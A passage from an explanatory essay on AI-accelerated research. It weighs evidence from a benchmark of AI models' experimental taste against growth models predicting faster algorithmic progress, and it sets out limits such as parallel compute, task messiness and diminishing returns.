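Both growth models apply a trend from single-chip tasks to laboratories that run many experiments at once on far more chips. A larger cluster can run more experiments in each round but doesn't add rounds. TasteVal's multiplier was measured one experiment at a time and may not apply to experiments run in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is likely to grow faster than the one they measured, but they haven't tested this.

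Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks are also less messy than real research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes. Using a list of 16 features that make work messy, they rated their tasks 7.5 on average, about twice the score of the tasks in one of METR's benchmarks. But they acknowledge that the features their tasks lack, such as coordinating with other agents in real time, are among the most important in frontier research.

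These differences probably affect the level of the multiplier more than its growth, which is what the growth models use. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by similar proportions. If every model's multiplier falls by about half, the doubling time stays the same. However, two models and four tasks are weak evidence that the effect is mostly on the level.

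Algorithms that help large models may also differ from those that help small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They illustrate the consequence with an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until T grows. In such a world, choosing experiments well on a fixed stock of chips would bring a burst of progress and then stop. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have more compute each year, however. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

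### When the easy improvements run out

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways that progress could accelerate now but stall later. First, there may be little room left for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed. Second, AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, and improving it further can never bring the total below 50%. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

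More accurate forecasts of a short list of candidates would also soon stop helping, because even a perfect forecaster can only pick the best one on the list. In the ranking model from the previous section, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.7 choosing from 16 candidates picks one about as good as the best of six random runs. A perfect forecaster would match the best of 16 random runs, which is less than three times as many. With 1,000 candidates, perfect forecasting would raise the number from about 50 to 1,000. To keep doubling the multiplier for years, models would have to write longer lists of candidates, propose better ones or learn more from each result.

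Better candidates may require ideas that current models don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute progress on TasteVal mainly to models getting better at tuning and adapting known methods, and no model invented a new one. If few useful methods are left to adapt, the trend could slow before the acceleration predicted by either growth model begins. On the other hand, they made little effort to improve each model's performance, the models' attempts cost far less than the experts', and laboratories may not yet train models specifically for experimental taste.

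Cunningham and colleagues think AI might speed up measurable optimisation long before it produces major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. But they don't rule out that tuning algorithms against benchmarks could by itself lead to a much more efficient way of learning.
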